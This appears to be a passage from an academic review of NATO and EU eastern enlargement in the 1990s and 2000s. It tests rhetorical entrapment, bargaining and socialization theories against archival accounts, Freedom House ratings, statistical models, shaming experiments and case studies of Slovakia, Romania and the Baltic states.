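Elections probably mattered more to the pace and form of enlargement. Sarotte (2019), in *How to Enlarge NATO*, describes a heated dispute between officials who wanted to offer a few countries full membership quickly and others who preferred to admit more countries in phases. According to a University of Oslo seminar notice, also titled *How to Enlarge NATO*, she used documents that the Clinton library and the defence and state departments declassified after she appealed. She attributes the outcome to Russian missteps, pressure from Central and Eastern European leaders and, above all, the November 1994 congressional victory of the Republicans, whose platform had called for faster enlargement.

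That victory cannot be the reason for the enlargement plan, because Lake's staff finished their first paper four weeks before the vote. The paper already provided for a full Article 5 guarantee to new members and a formal NATO process beginning in December. The Republicans had published their platform when the paper was finished, so Democrats may have been trying to get ahead of them. The election result could still explain why Clinton backed Lake and Holbrooke so firmly in the December meeting. William Perry, Aspin's successor as defence secretary, had asked for that meeting because he doubted the policy, but he then helped to carry it out.

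In War on the Rocks' *Promises Made, Promises Broken*, Goldgeier notes that scholars still dispute whether the United States assured the Russians that NATO would not take in former Warsaw Pact countries. The dispute matters for entrapment theory because, if past words bound western governments in general, words spoken to Russia should have bound them too. Entrapment theorists can answer that Russia was outside the liberal community and that officials had spoken to its leaders mostly in private. A realist would say that the Americans kept the promises they wanted to keep. The December paper is consistent with either view. It was meant to reassure Moscow that NATO would not expand in 1995, but also to refuse Russia any share in the decision.

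### Did the allies follow or give way?

Schimmelfennig classified the sixteen allies by whether they wanted to enlarge soon and by whether they later wanted to invite three countries or five.

| | Three new members | Five, including Romania and Slovenia |
|---|---|---|
| Early enlargement | United States, Germany, Denmark, Netherlands, Norway | Belgium, Luxembourg |
| No early enlargement | Britain, Iceland | France, Italy, Canada, Greece, Portugal, Spain, Turkey |

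Nine of NATO's sixteen members were reluctant to enlarge early, and the European supporters of early enlargement were all in the north and east of the alliance, nearest to Poland. France feared that a larger NATO would preserve American dominance in Europe and strengthen Germany, and proposed looser arrangements instead. Italy cared more about the Mediterranean. Britain worried about Russia's reaction and about weakening NATO as a military organisation, and its ministers warned that NATO was not a "social club". These positions follow national interests closely, so they don't fit the habit and socialization explanations.

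NATO then followed Washington at each step. It adopted the Partnership for Peace soon after the American agencies had agreed on it. In December 1994 its ministers commissioned a study of enlargement, as Lake's staff had planned in October. The study, published in September 1995, built on principles that Perry had set out earlier that year. Hermann von Richthofen, the German ambassador to NATO, complained that Washington was presenting its allies with decisions it had already made, although his government was among the most supportive of enlargement. NATO's own officials had little influence, and one told Schimmelfennig, "Substance is not our role."

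The Europeans had good reasons to go along with NATO enlargement. They had failed to end the wars in Yugoslavia on their own, might need American protection if Russia became hostile again, and mostly preferred American leadership to French or German leadership. These reasons may be enough to explain their consent.

Schimmelfennig sees signs that American power doesn't explain the allies' consent. No member publicly opposed enlargement in principle. Reluctant members also didn't demand concessions in return for their consent, although Clinton's public commitment and need for a success should have given them a strong bargaining position. The exception was Turkey, which for a while threatened to block the new members unless the EU recognised it as a candidate. But a power-based account can also explain this restraint, because allies that depend on the United States may consent without being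 threatened and may not dare to demand concessions.

The best evidence of shame again concerns France. Paul Gallis, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, said that moral pressure from Poland and other candidates did more to silence the French than any American pressure. The French government had reportedly criticised enlargement fiercely behind closed doors, but it felt vulnerable to the charge of a "new Yalta" and to memories of 1939, when France had failed to save Poland. Pascal Boniface, a French strategist, gave a more practical reason for the silence. Once enlargement was certain, France had nothing to gain from letting the Eastern Europeans think that it alone wanted to keep them out. This is concern for reputation, as entrapment theory predicts, but it took effect only after others had decided the matter. Gallis was also an outside observer, and Schimmelfennig's list of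 interviews includes nobody from the French government.

British motives were just as mixed. Accusations about Yalta hurt in London because Polish soldiers had fought for Britain and Britain had taken part in the conference. The government also feared that it would lose its special relationship with the United States and that Germany might leave the alliance. Admiral Ulrich Weisser, Rühe's planning director, wrote in a 1999 book that British officials told the Poles that Britain would help enlargement go ahead if Germany were not hesitating. Weisser had his own reasons to make the British look devious, but if he is right, Britain, which had been slowing enlargement, had begun to compete for the candidates' gratitude.

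In the 1995 study, the allies also took care not to trap themselves. They wrote that there was "no fixed or rigid list" of criteria and that they would decide case by case. A NATO official who helped draft the study told Schimmelfennig that this was the study's most important paragraph, because the allies did not want to create an irresistible momentum. Lake's staff had likewise advised against an explicit checklist. These precautions are good evidence that governments expected their words to constrain them. They also show that a government can foresee entrapment and word its commitments so that it can still refuse.

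### Three or five

The allies argued in public about how many countries to invite. Before the Madrid summit of July 1997, France pressed hardest for a larger group and above all for Romania, which it regarded as its candidate. Italy backed Slovenia as well as Romania, to balance the alliance's eastward expansion with new members in the south. Britain would have accepted Slovenia but not Romania. In Germany, Rühe wanted three new members, while Kinkel said he could accept three, four or five. Schimmelfennig thinks Kinkel's statement was an easy way to show loyalty to France, because the German government considered the matter settled.

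The United States wanted to invite three countries, and NATO did. The Americans were already worried that if NATO admitted Slovenia and Romania at once, the Baltic states might be the only credible candidates left for the next round, which would then mean a confrontation with Russia. The summit declaration did mention Romania, Slovenia and the Baltic states, so those who had wanted more invitations could cite it later.

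Schimmelfennig attributes the open quarrel to the weakness of the norm. NATO's principles made it hard to argue against admitting Poland, but they offered no reason to admit Poland and refuse Slovenia. This seems right about why the allies spoke up. Governments that had kept quiet about their doubts could ask for more members without looking ungenerous. But the outcome fits entrapment theory poorly. At least in Slovenia's case, the United States got its way even though it had the weaker argument by NATO's own standard and most of its allies disagreed.

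A later episode supports the same conclusion. Stanley Sloan of the Congressional Research Service designed an initiative for Senator William Roth to have NATO invite Slovenia at its 1999 Washington summit. Sloan set out to show that Slovenia met the criteria in NATO's own study at least as well as the new members did. This was the kind of shaming that rhetorical entrapment describes, but the Clinton administration rejected the proposal because it didn't want to fight for ratification again for a single small country.

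### The Senate

The Senate vote, which required a two-thirds majority, was the one stage the American president could not control by giving orders. His administration created a special office under Jeremy Rosner to run the campaign. Bruce Jackson, a Republican who also worked for the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, founded a private committee to help. The office and the committee told conservative senators, especially Jesse Helms, that enlargement would not weaken NATO as a military alliance or give Russia a say in it. They reminded trade unionists that they had supported Solidarity, the Polish union. They also brought in Poles who had fought in Normandy and Americans who had fought beside them. Jackson told Schimmelfennig, "What was selling was the values."

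The Senate approved the three accessions on 30 April 1998 by 80 votes to 19. Senator John Warner's amendment to impose a three-year pause before any further enlargement failed by 59 votes to 41.

The campaign is a clear case of rhetorical action, but its effect is uncertain. Large majorities in Congress had already voted for measures supporting enlargement, so the treaty might have passed comfortably without Rosner and Jackson. Most of those who describe the campaign as decisive are the people who ran it. The vote on Warner's amendment also suggests that many senators agreed to admit these three countries without accepting a general duty to admit democracies.

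### Do shared values and American power fit together?

Schimmelfennig claims that shared liberal values explain which countries NATO admitted and that American power drove the decisions. Both claims can be true if values determined which countries were eligible and the United States decided whether and when to invite them.

Freedom House's ratings for 1996–97 suggest that democratic values only partly explain which countries NATO invited. On its scale for democratic institutions, where 1 is best and 7 worst, the Czech Republic scored 1.38, Hungary and Poland 1.44, Slovenia 1.88 and each of the Baltic states 2.06. Bulgaria and Slovakia scored 3.81, and Romania, France's favourite, had the worst score of the ten at 3.88. The three countries NATO invited had the best scores, but by far the largest gap comes after the Baltic states, so an alliance that admitted every reliable democracy would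 have invited seven countries.

Values may also have shaped the decision through the Americans rather than through the alliance. Lake and Clinton seem to have wanted to promote democracy before they cared about NATO. If an alliance's strongest member shares its values, that member's power and the alliance's norms will favor the same outcome, so the outcome can't show which was responsible. A purely self-interested alliance would also prefer democratic newcomers, since they are less likely to drag it into wars.

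Schimmelfennig therefore ends by asking whether NATO would have enlarged without American power, or without the talk of values. Goldgeier and Itzkowitz Shifrinson (2020), in *Evaluating NATO Enlargement*, also consider counterfactuals particularly important for judging the consequences of enlargement. Schimmelfennig looks for an answer in other cases. Thomas Risse-Kappen found that the allies influenced American policy during Cold War crises when alliance norms were on their side, which suggests that American power alone was not always enough. The quarrel over Slovenia is a counterexample from the enlargement itself.

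He also compares NATO with the EU and infers that American dominance wasn't necessary. This comparison is a weaker control than it looks because the two decisions weren't independent. Rühe argued for NATO membership partly because the candidates were going to join the EU, and Lake's staff wanted to coordinate the two enlargements.

The evidence so far suggests that the reluctant allies were following the United States more than they were entrapped. The candidates had been making moral appeals since 1991 without winning a commitment to membership, and the allies moved within weeks of an American decision. Shame best explains why France and Britain gave way so quietly. The norm of admitting democracies may have had a larger effect, since an American plan to admit three dictatorships would surely have met open resistance, but this was never tested.

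### The Baltic states

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania are a harder test, because NATO had stronger reasons to refuse them. They had been part of the Soviet Union, they border Russia, and many western strategists thought nobody could defend them. Mälksoo's *Enabling NATO Enlargement* (2004) traces how western officials and commentators talked about the three countries, and adds thirteen interviews with diplomats and politicians.

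In the mid-1990s these officials mostly treated the Baltic states as "former Soviet Union". Perry said in September 1996 that they were not yet ready for the responsibilities of Article 5. They had been building their armed forces from nothing, but Mälksoo argues that their unreadiness was also a convenient excuse for not upsetting Moscow. Ronald Asmus, one of the RAND analysts who had argued for enlargement in 1993, told Mälksoo that many westerners also doubted that Eastern Europe was quite European, but that "people did not say it explicitly or put it in writing". If he is right, historians won't find this motive in the files.

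The White House papers complicate her account of the early years, because they show that Washington was more open to Baltic membership than it sounded in public. In October 1994 Lake's staff already wanted to keep the door open for the Baltic states, against the wishes of allies who preferred to stop at Poland and its neighbours. In December, Vershbow and colleagues still held this view but advised against emphasising it, even in private discussions within NATO, because of Russian sensitivities.

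According to Mälksoo, the Baltic states became the test of whether NATO meant what it had said after Madrid. American officials had justified enlargement as undoing the injustice of Yalta, and few countries had a stronger claim to be its victims. Albright had promised in 1997 that no European democracy would be excluded "because of where it sits on the map", and Russia was not supposed to have a veto. The EU opened accession talks with Estonia in 1998, so Estonia's Soviet past evidently did not bar it from joining. Mälksoo concludes that NATO had become "entangled in its own words" by 2002, when it invited all three states at its Prague summit.

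Germany's behaviour in these years helps to separate the effects of interest from those of persuasion. Germany had supported the first round, but once Poland and the Czech Republic were members, it was no longer on the alliance's frontier and became less supportive of a second round. In 2000 a state secretary in its defence ministry said in Tallinn that NATO could not expand further without Russian consent. Poland, now on the frontier, began to advocate for the Baltic states. Neither position followed from a settled belief about which countries belonged in NATO.

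The Baltic invitation fits entrapment better than the first round. The reluctant allies had little to gain, and the candidates could point to a general promise that covered them by name. But the promise had also become easier to keep. Poland's relations with Russia improved after it joined, and after the attacks of September 2001 Russia and the United States were working together against terrorism. The United States again took the lead, with a speech by President George W. Bush in Warsaw in June 2001, and the Baltic states' strong attachment to the Americans made them attractive allies. Mälksoo acknowledges these strategic motives, but her method is better at showing how western governments came to find the invitation possible than why they issued it. To show why, one would have to know whether they would have kept the promise if Russia had been as hostile to it as in 1996.

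## Statistical and experimental tests

The Baltic invitation is a single case in which a promise, American backing and a friendlier Russia all favoured the same outcome. Comparing many countries can show which factors usually accompany admission. Schimmelfennig did much of this work to test his liberal community hypothesis, that the organizations' decisions about a state depend on how far it follows liberal norms. Constructivist and entrapment theories both predict this pattern.

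### Ten candidates in 1997

The simplest comparison is between the five countries that began accession talks with the EU in 1998 and the five that had to wait. Schimmelfennig used Freedom House's ratings for 1996–97, shortly before the Commission wrote its opinions on the candidates. The ratings run from 1 (best) to 7 (worst).

| Candidate | Talks in 1998 | Political rights | Civil liberties | Democratic institutions | Economic reform |
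|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech Republic | yes | 1 | 2 | 1.38 | 1.88 |
| Estonia | yes | 1 | 2 | 2.06 | 2.13 |
| Hungary | yes | 1 | 2 | 1.44 | 1.63 |
| Poland | yes | 1 | 2 | 1.44 | 2.00 |
| Slovenia | yes | 1 | 2 | 1.88 | 2.38 |
| Lithuania | no | 1 | 2 | 2.06 | 2.50 |
| Latvia | no | 2 | 2 | 2.06 | 2.50 |
| Bulgaria | no | 2 | 3 | 3.81 | 5.38 |
| Romania | no | 2 | 3 | 3.88 | 4.63 |
| Slovakia | no | 2 | 4 | 3.81 | 3.38 |

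All five invited countries scored 1 for political rights and 2 for civil liberties, level with the EU's own members. Of the five that had to wait, only Lithuania had the same ratings. If the EU had chosen five of the ten countries at random, the chance of picking only countries with these ratings would have been 6 in 252, or about 2 percent. Polity, an academic database of political institutions, gave Lithuania 10 out of 10 for democracy and Estonia 8, so Lithuania had the better claim on democratic merit.

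Every country the EU invited had an economic rating of 2.38 or better, and every other candidate had 2.50 or worse. The three Baltic states had identical scores for democratic institutions, and the EU chose the one with the best economic score. This fits Schimmelfennig's explanation, because he counts an open market economy among the community's principles. It fits a bargaining explanation equally well, because a candidate with a working market economy should cost the existing members less. Ten countries are too few to decide between the two explanations when the more democratic candidates had mostly also gone furthest with economic reform.

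### More clubs, more countries, more years

For a harder test, *Liberal Community and Enlargement* (Schimmelfennig, 2002) added the Council of Europe, a separate organisation that promotes human rights and democracy. Besides accessions, it examined the first formal ties between a state and an organisation, applications, and suspensions or exclusions. According to *The event history of enlargement* (Schimmelfennig, 2003), the data start with the founding of each organisation and include up to 53 countries.

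An event-history model estimates how likely an event, such as a country's accession, is in a given year if it has not happened yet. It also estimates how that likelihood changes with the country's characteristics, such as how democratic it is.

Compliance with democratic standards was the only variable that stayed statistically significant across the different organisations, events and periods. This is stronger evidence than the comparison of ten candidates, partly because it does not rest on the Council of Europe alone. That organisation has no farm subsidies or defence guarantee to share, so its members give up little by admitting a democracy, and a result found only there would not apply to NATO or the EU. Statistical significance means that chance is an unlikely explanation, but it does not measure how much democracy raised a country's prospects. During the Cold War, most of the undemocratic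 states in the region also belonged to the opposing camp, so a rule against admitting communist states would have excluded nearly the same countries as a rule in favour of democracies. Researchers can distinguish the two rules only through a few states, such as Portugal, Spain and Turkey.

In a 2018 conference paper, *EU Membership Norms and Decision-Making on Membership Eligibility*, Thomas and Statsch collected 50 decisions from 1957 to 2017 in which the EU or its predecessors judged whether a state was eligible to join. Of these, 39 were positive and 11 negative. They compared several rules by counting how many of the decisions each would have predicted.

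| Rule for who is eligible | Decisions that fit |
|---|---|
| every state that asks | 39 of 50 (78%) |
| states that fit the membership norm of the period | 33 of 42 (79%) |
| states that lie at least partly in Europe | 39 of 50 (78%) |
| states at least as liberal as the least liberal member | 29 of 48 (60%) |
| states at least as liberal as the average member | 21 of 48 (44%) |
| states poorer than the poorest member | 30 of 50 (60%) |
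| states with a below-average risk of conflict | 18 of 37 (49%) |
| states in NATO or with a clear path into it | 21 of 50 (42%) |

The second row uses the changing norm that Thomas traced in his earlier work. States always had to be European. They also had to be non-communist until 1961, then parliamentary democracies until 1969, then liberal democracies until 2005. Thomas and Statsch think the members shared no definite norm after 2005, so they leave later decisions out of that row.

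The paper presents the 79 percent accuracy as strong support for membership norms, but a rule that always predicts acceptance does equally well. Of the 42 decisions up to 2005, that rule gets 34 right and the norm gets 33. The norm is better at predicting refusals, getting five of the eight in those years right, while the other rule misses them all. This count is a little uncertain, because the paper's list of decisions has eight refusals up to 2005 while its cross-tabulation has thirteen.

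In a regression on 37 of the decisions that held location, wealth and conflict risk constant, fitting the norm multiplied the odds of a positive decision by about 27. The 95 percent confidence interval, calculated from the paper's standard error, runs from about 2 to about 350, so the effect is probably real but the estimate of its size is very imprecise. How liberal a state was compared with the existing members had no significant effect. This suggests that governments considered whether a country met the standard of the time and cared little about how far it exceeded it.

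The dataset also counts Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland as eligible from 1990, when the EC proposed agreements that did not mention membership. Governments could therefore accept that a country belonged in principle and still offer it only association. Entrapment theory is about how governments move from accepting that a country is eligible to offering it membership, which a study of eligibility does not cover.

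### Who applies and who gets in

A state can join only if it wants to, and democracies may want to more often. Suppose 8 out of 10 democracies and 2 out of 10 dictatorships apply to a club, which admits half of each group's applicants without considering their politics. Four democracies and one dictatorship get in, so democracy seems to quadruple a country's chances of joining even though it had no effect on the club's decisions.

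Mattli and Plümper (2002) argued that most theories of enlargement explained only why the EU might want new members. They built a formal model in which a post-communist country's demand for membership depends on its type of regime and its willingness to reform its economy.

Plümper, Schneider and Troeger (2006), in *The Politics of EU Eastern Enlargement*, use a Heckman selection model to estimate which countries apply for EU membership and which applicants the EU accepts. The estimate of acceptance corrects for the fact that applicants are not a random sample of countries. In their account, a country's level of democracy and the extent of its market reform together determine whether it applies. The EU then decides largely by watching how the applicant carries out the reforms required by EU law.

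If they are right, much of the link between democracy and membership arises before the EU has decided anything, which would weaken Schimmelfennig's reading of his results for the whole region. His study treats applications and accessions as separate events, but only the joint model corrects one for the other. The objection has less force against the 1997 comparison, since all ten countries had applied by then. It doesn't help the bargaining explanation much either. A country that adopts EU law becomes less of a burden to admit, but it also shows that it accepts the community's rules, and the model cannot show which of these the governments cared about.

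Kimball's 2019 conference draft, *Managing risks, side payments, and simultaneous institutional enlargements*, starts from bargaining theory. She models NATO and EU offers to twelve states jointly, because the candidates were negotiating with both organizations at once. States with more American security agreements were more likely to receive a NATO offer, but not an EU offer. Lower political risk was associated with NATO offers, and lower risk for investors with EU offers. Kimball calls the American agreements side payments, although they went to candidates rather than reluctant members. She thinks they reassured the other allies about a candidate's quality.

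Her results fit the evidence that Washington led NATO's enlargement. But the agreements may have followed the decision, since a government that expects to invite a country has reason to start working with its army. Political risk is also hard to separate from liberal values, because countries with stable, accountable institutions usually look less risky.

Kimball also summarises a 2016 study in which Schwarz compared eight candidates for EU membership. Schwarz found that political transformation was necessary for accession but not enough without a sound reform policy and other conditions, such as economic transformation. This finding fits the bargaining theorists' view of shared values better than the constructivists'.

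### Why the correlation settles so little

Bargaining theory also implies that a self-interested club would prefer democracies. Schimmelfennig concedes that admitting illiberal states to the EU would make its membership more diverse, raise the risk of serious internal conflict and make decisions harder to reach.

The influence may also run from enlargement to democracy. Staehr (2011) concludes in *Democratic and Market-Economic Reforms in the Postcommunist Countries* that EU enlargement strengthened democracy in the region, possibly to the detriment of market reform. Some candidates may have scored well in 1997 partly because the EU had promised them membership in 1993.

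These models also lack a measure of shame. A minister may support Polish membership because he admires Poland's democracy, expects its membership to cost little, or fears looking selfish in front of his colleagues. The data would be the same in each case, showing that Poland is democratic and that the EU admitted it. Schimmelfennig called his comparison of the ten candidates a "correlational account" that still needed an explanation of the process.

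The pattern may not have lasted. In the debate that Leuffen and colleagues published, Schimmelfennig wrote that it would be useful to repeat his analysis for the past twenty years. Nobody appears to have done so with the same method. The nearest attempt, Tiede and Shyrokykh's *European Enlargement and Rule of Law Conditionality*, follows 23 countries through four waves of enlargement from about 1996 to 2024. Progress on democracy, human rights and the rule of law varied considerably between eras, and improvements did not necessarily come before favourable decisions.

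This is evidence against the idea that the EU rewards progress, but weaker evidence against the liberal community hypothesis, which concerns a country's level of democracy. A candidate that already has good institutions can join without improving them.

### Experiments on shaming

Experiments can test whether shaming turns people against a government, a step that the country statistics miss. The best example is a study of climate policy, *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, in which Tingley and Tomz chose the Paris Agreement of 2015 because it relies on social pressure and has no formal penalties.

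In their main experiment, 2,884 American adults read about a future in which the United States had joined the agreement and pledged to cut its carbon emissions by 25 percent. Each participant read one of three randomly assigned outcomes, in which the government passed no new laws, cut emissions by 5 percent or kept its pledge in full. Half also read that many countries had said the United States "should be ashamed of itself". All participants then said whether they approved of the government's actions.

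| Government's conduct | Approval without foreign criticism | Approval with foreign criticism |
|---|---|---|
| no action | 17% | 16% |
| 5 percent cut | 64% | 42% |
| 25 percent cut | 73% | 70% |

Criticism lowered approval of a government that had partly kept its promise, by 24 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans. It made no real difference to a government that had done nothing, which few people approved of anyway, or to one that had fully kept its promise. Without criticism, going from a 5 percent cut to a 25 percent cut gained the government 9 points of approval. The gain was about 30 points if foreign countries criticised only the 5 percent cut.

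The EC in 1991 was in a similar position to the government that made the small cut. Its leaders had talked about overcoming Europe's division and then offered association, which was a step in that direction but a smaller one than they had implied. If people judge foreign policy as these Americans judged climate policy, shaming should do the most damage to governments in this position.

A further experiment with 1,160 people tested an apology. When the government admitted that its critics were right and said it would work to do more, the loss of approval for the 5 percent cut shrank from 22 points to 8. Defiance, tested on another 1,214 people, did little to change opinion.

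The apology resembles what the brakemen did at Copenhagen. They accepted the goal of enlargement and postponed its costs, but gave their critics a new promise to quote. The experiment stopped after one exchange, and Tingley and Tomz say they don't know how long the public would accept the excuse if no action followed.

A final experiment, in January 2021, found that shaming by allies was not significantly more effective than shaming by other countries. This fits poorly with entrapment theory, which expects governments to care most about the opinion of their own community. Earlier studies of human rights found that criticism from allies works better, so whether allies have more influence may depend on the subject.

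Promises alone can also change what voters want. Tingley (2019), in *International Commitments and Domestic Opinion*, reports survey experiments in which Americans were much more willing to support emission controls when their government had joined the Paris Agreement, even though the government set its own target and was not bound to meet it.

### From survey respondents to ministers

These experiments measure how voters react. Voters were not pushing the EU towards enlargement, and most would never have learned which minister had objected in a closed meeting. Tingley and Tomz point out that they measured only how people would react if they heard the criticism. They also asked about policies, and think the effect on approval of particular politicians might have been smaller.

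It is hard to say whether the experiments overstate or understate the effect in the Council. A minister who will meet the same colleagues again has more to lose than an online survey respondent, who risks nothing by disapproving of the government, but he also has trained staff to find him a better excuse. In his 2003 book, Schimmelfennig expected the community's norms to have more influence the more public a decision was, but in 2024 he argued that governments under strong pressure from their own voters are harder to shame. These claims are in tension, but both can be true if publicity strengthens the norms' influence only where the public shares them.

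UC San Diego's *Naming and Shaming Can Be Effective to Get Countries to Act* describes a survey of climate-policy experts who are "in the room" when governments decide. Of them, 77 percent agreed with using the Paris Agreement's reporting system to compare countries' efforts, and 57 percent expected naming and shaming to have a substantial effect on their own country's policy. These experts know their governments better than outside researchers do. But they were predicting an effect, not reporting what ministers had done, and people who work on climate policy may hope that pressure will help their cause.

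A closer test would put serving or former officials into a simulated Council meeting and instruct some of them to represent a country that would lose from admitting a new member. In half of the meetings, another delegation would read out that country's past declarations about a united Europe, and in the other half it would talk about trade. Afterwards, everyone would privately rank the outcomes. Entrapment predicts that the losers would object less often after hearing the declarations, but that their private rankings would stay the same. If their rankings also changed, the declarations would have persuaded them. If the losers objected equally often in both sets of meetings and stopped only when somebody offered them money, that would favour the bargaining explanation.

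## Studies inside the candidate countries

The socialization account holds that the candidates first learned the values of NATO and the EU, and that the members admitted them for that reason. The alternative is that candidates passed the laws the two organizations wanted because they would not have got in otherwise. In the mid-2000s, several political scientists studied the candidates' officials, parliaments and parties to find out which was true.

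### NATO as a teacher

Gheciu (2005), in *Security Institutions as Agents of Socialization*, makes the strongest claim for learning. She argues that NATO used teaching and persuasion in the Czech Republic and Romania to spread liberal-democratic ideas about security, such as civilian control of the armed forces. The teaching depended on both sides accepting their roles as teacher and student, on the students identifying with the western community that NATO claimed to embody, and on regular meetings between the two. For example, a Romanian officer who already thought of his country as western could see a NATO course as help, while another might have resented it as interference.

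According to Gheciu, the teaching also made later arguments easier, because once officials shared NATO's way of describing security, western advisers could present a particular request as an application of ideas the officials already accepted. She concludes that NATO often changed how Czechs and Romanians defined their national identity and interests, as well as how they behaved, which would count as thick socialization.

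Her book of the same year has a chapter on the alliance's methods, *NATO’s Socialization Practices in the Post–Cold War Period*, followed by a long chapter on each country and a list of interviews from 1999 and 2000. The Czech Republic joined NATO in March 1999, so Czech officials no longer had to impress anybody to get in, while Romanian officials still did. A Czech official who defended the alliance's norms in 2000 is therefore better evidence of persuasion than a Romanian who did, although the Czech was also talking to a western researcher about ideas his career might now depend on.

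Her conditions also limit the claim, because if teaching works only on people who already identify with the West, NATO was refining a commitment they already had. The officials who attended its courses were also probably the ones most inclined to agree with what it taught.

### Sixty-four attempts to change a law

Kelley (2004), in *International Actors on the Domestic Scene*, followed how parliaments legislated on ethnic minorities in Estonia, Latvia, Romania and Slovakia from 1991 to 1999 and interviewed 76 people. These laws were hard to change. About 700,000 people in Latvia, mostly Russian speakers, had no citizenship after independence, and nationalist politicians in Romania and Slovakia won votes by attacking the Hungarian minority.

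Kelley divided the record into 64 cases, each covering one issue under one government. The EU and the Council of Europe could make membership conditional on a change in the law. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), to which all four countries already belonged, could only advise, praise or shame, methods Kelley calls socialization-based. She judged whether each law ended up compatible with international standards.

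| What the organisations did | Compatible | Partly compatible | Not compatible | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 2 | 2 | 16 | 20 |
| persuasion, praise or shaming only | 2 | 5 | 18 | 25 |
| the same, with membership at stake | 14 | 2 | 3 | 19 |

Persuasion and shaming alone had little effect. Linking a law to membership made a large difference, even where domestic opposition was strong. In such cases, Kelley's statistical model predicts a 3 percent chance of a compatible law from persuasion and shaming alone, and 57 percent once membership was at stake. Where opposition was weak, the predicted chance from persuasion and shaming alone was 74 percent, although this figure rests on five or fewer observations.

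The organisations never used conditionality without also giving advice, so the table can't show what conditionality would have achieved alone. Years of advice might also have helped bring about a change that came only when membership was mentioned. Kelley replies that advice often went on for years without any effect until somebody linked the change to membership. The OSCE had been asking Estonia since 1992 to give citizenship to stateless children. The Commission took up the request in its 1997 report on Estonia's progress, and in November 1998 it called parliament's inaction regrettable. Parliament passed the change the next month. Liia Hanni, a member of parliament, told Kelley that she had changed her vote because of the link to EU membership.

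Politicians also seldom gave moral reasons for these laws, though they might have preferred to look principled. Some of Kelley's interviewees described politicians who were very polite to the OSCE's commissioner for minorities but mocked his suggestions as soon as he left.

Kelley measured the methods used and the laws that resulted, but did not measure what anyone believed. A minister might be sincerely persuaded and still lack the votes to pass a law, so her results don't refute Gheciu's. They may even help to explain them, because Kelley finds softer methods most successful where few people object, and civilian control of the army did not threaten most voters the way citizenship for Russian speakers did.

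One of her cases bears directly on entrapment. When the Council of Europe invited Romania to join in 1993, it asked for a law on national minorities, in keeping with commitments the Romanian government had made. Romania joined but then did little. In March 1994, Council officials returned and publicly declared that the government had only partly met its obligations. The government made more promises, formed a coalition with three nationalist parties in January 1995, and never passed the law. Publicly exposing the gap between the government's commitments and its conduct didn't make it comply, because Romania was already a member and the government cared more about its nationalist partners than its reputation with the Council.

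Defenders of entrapment theory could fairly reply that Romania's leaders were newcomers with little standing in the community to lose. But that implies that shaming is likely to work on long-standing members and hardly at all on the candidates.

### Why the same offer worked in some countries and failed in others

In *Strategic Calculation and International Socialization*, Schimmelfennig (2005) offers a rationalist theory of how candidates adopt norms. He treats socialization as reinforcement, in which a government keeps to liberal norms as long as it gains more than it loses by doing so, at home and abroad. He argues that for countries that broke liberal norms at first, the prospect of joining the EU and NATO was necessary for lasting compliance but not always sufficient. Conditionality worked where the main parties were all liberal or where liberal and anti-liberal parties competed for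 power, but it failed in anti-liberal regimes.

*International Socialization in Europe* (2006), by Frank Schimmelfennig, Stefan Engert and Heiko Knobel, compares Belarus, Estonia, Latvia, Montenegro, Northern Cyprus, Romania, Serbia, Slovakia and Turkey. It uses qualitative comparative analysis, a method that records each condition as present or absent and looks for the combinations that accompany success. The offer of EU or NATO membership was necessary for governments to adopt liberal democratic norms, but it worked only where complying did little to weaken their hold on power. Governments that relied on breaking the norms to stay in office usually refused, except when the organisations were about to open or conclude accession talks and membership was close enough to outweigh a greater loss of power.

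The method records conditions only as present or absent, which loses information, and nine countries as different as Turkey and Estonia may have differed in ways it didn't record. The book's strength is that it includes failures such as Belarus, where the same offer achieved nothing. A study of only the countries that joined would have missed them.

Vladimír Mečiar governed Slovakia for most of the period until 1998, from late 1994 in coalition with the Slovak National Party, which wanted to be able to prosecute Hungarian politicians for what they said abroad about Slovakia. In January 1996, Mečiar's party promised it a harsher penal code in return for its votes to ratify a friendship treaty with Hungary. Western governments wanted the treaty, and Mečiar expected it to speed up Slovakia's path to EU membership, so conditionality had helped to bring about the promise of a harsher penal code.

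Parliament passed the new code in spring 1996. It would have allowed courts to jail people for organising "subversive" rallies but did not define the word. The EU welcomed the treaty, criticised the code, and pointed out that Slovakia had applied for membership. President Michal Kováč, an opponent of Mečiar, returned the code to parliament. Parliament passed a milder version that December, and Kováč returned it on a technicality. The third attempt failed in February 1997, when some coalition members defected. The Commission's opinion on Slovakia was due that summer.

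Kelley doubts that the defectors had been persuaded. They had voted the other way only a few months earlier, and the organisations had made little effort to convince them since. The code's sponsors had also softened it slightly after the earlier votes, which should have made it easier to support. Her interpretation is plausible, though she infers their motives from the timing and from what other politicians told her.

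Mečiar gave way on the penal code because it wasn't essential to his power, but he didn't give way on the election rules, the ban on bilingual school certificates or a minority language law. According to an article in the Journal of Democracy, NATO refused him an invitation in 1997 because of concerns about his government. The EU also left Slovakia out of its first group. His party still won the most votes in 1998, so exclusion had not turned most of his supporters against him. He lost office because the other parties could form a majority without him.

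The new prime minister, Mikuláš Dzurinda, brought a Hungarian party into the government. His government restored the bilingual certificates and passed a minority language law, but Dzurinda hardly defended the law on principle. He told critics in 1999 that it had not been his idea, and his chief EU negotiator, Ján Figeľ, warned that without it a "big question mark" would hang over the accession talks. Even a coalition of convinced democrats needed the EU as an excuse to pass the law. The whole episode took place in public, and it can be explained without assuming that anyone had learned new values.

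### Did NATO's offer spread democracy?

American officials had defended NATO's enlargement partly as a way of promoting democracy. Reiter, in *Why NATO Enlargement Does Not Spread Democracy*, replied in 2001 that membership had not correlated with the spread of democracy during or after the Cold War. The histories of three members support him. Portugal joined as a dictatorship, officers ruled Greece from 1967 to 1974, and the Turkish army overthrew elected governments, yet all three countries remained members.

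Epstein's *Nato Enlargement and the Spread of Democracy* (2005) argues more narrowly that NATO's conditions helped consolidate democracy by strengthening civilian control over the armed forces, above all in Poland. Webber also finds a more precise case for NATO's democratic effect in the transformation of post-communist armies. Gheciu describes this kind of change, and it doesn't contradict Reiter, since a country can have both an army under civilian control and a captured judiciary. In *Why NATO Enlargement Was a Good Idea* (2016), Epstein still defended enlargement but acknowledged that Russia's conduct seemed to confirm the worst fears of enlargement's critics.

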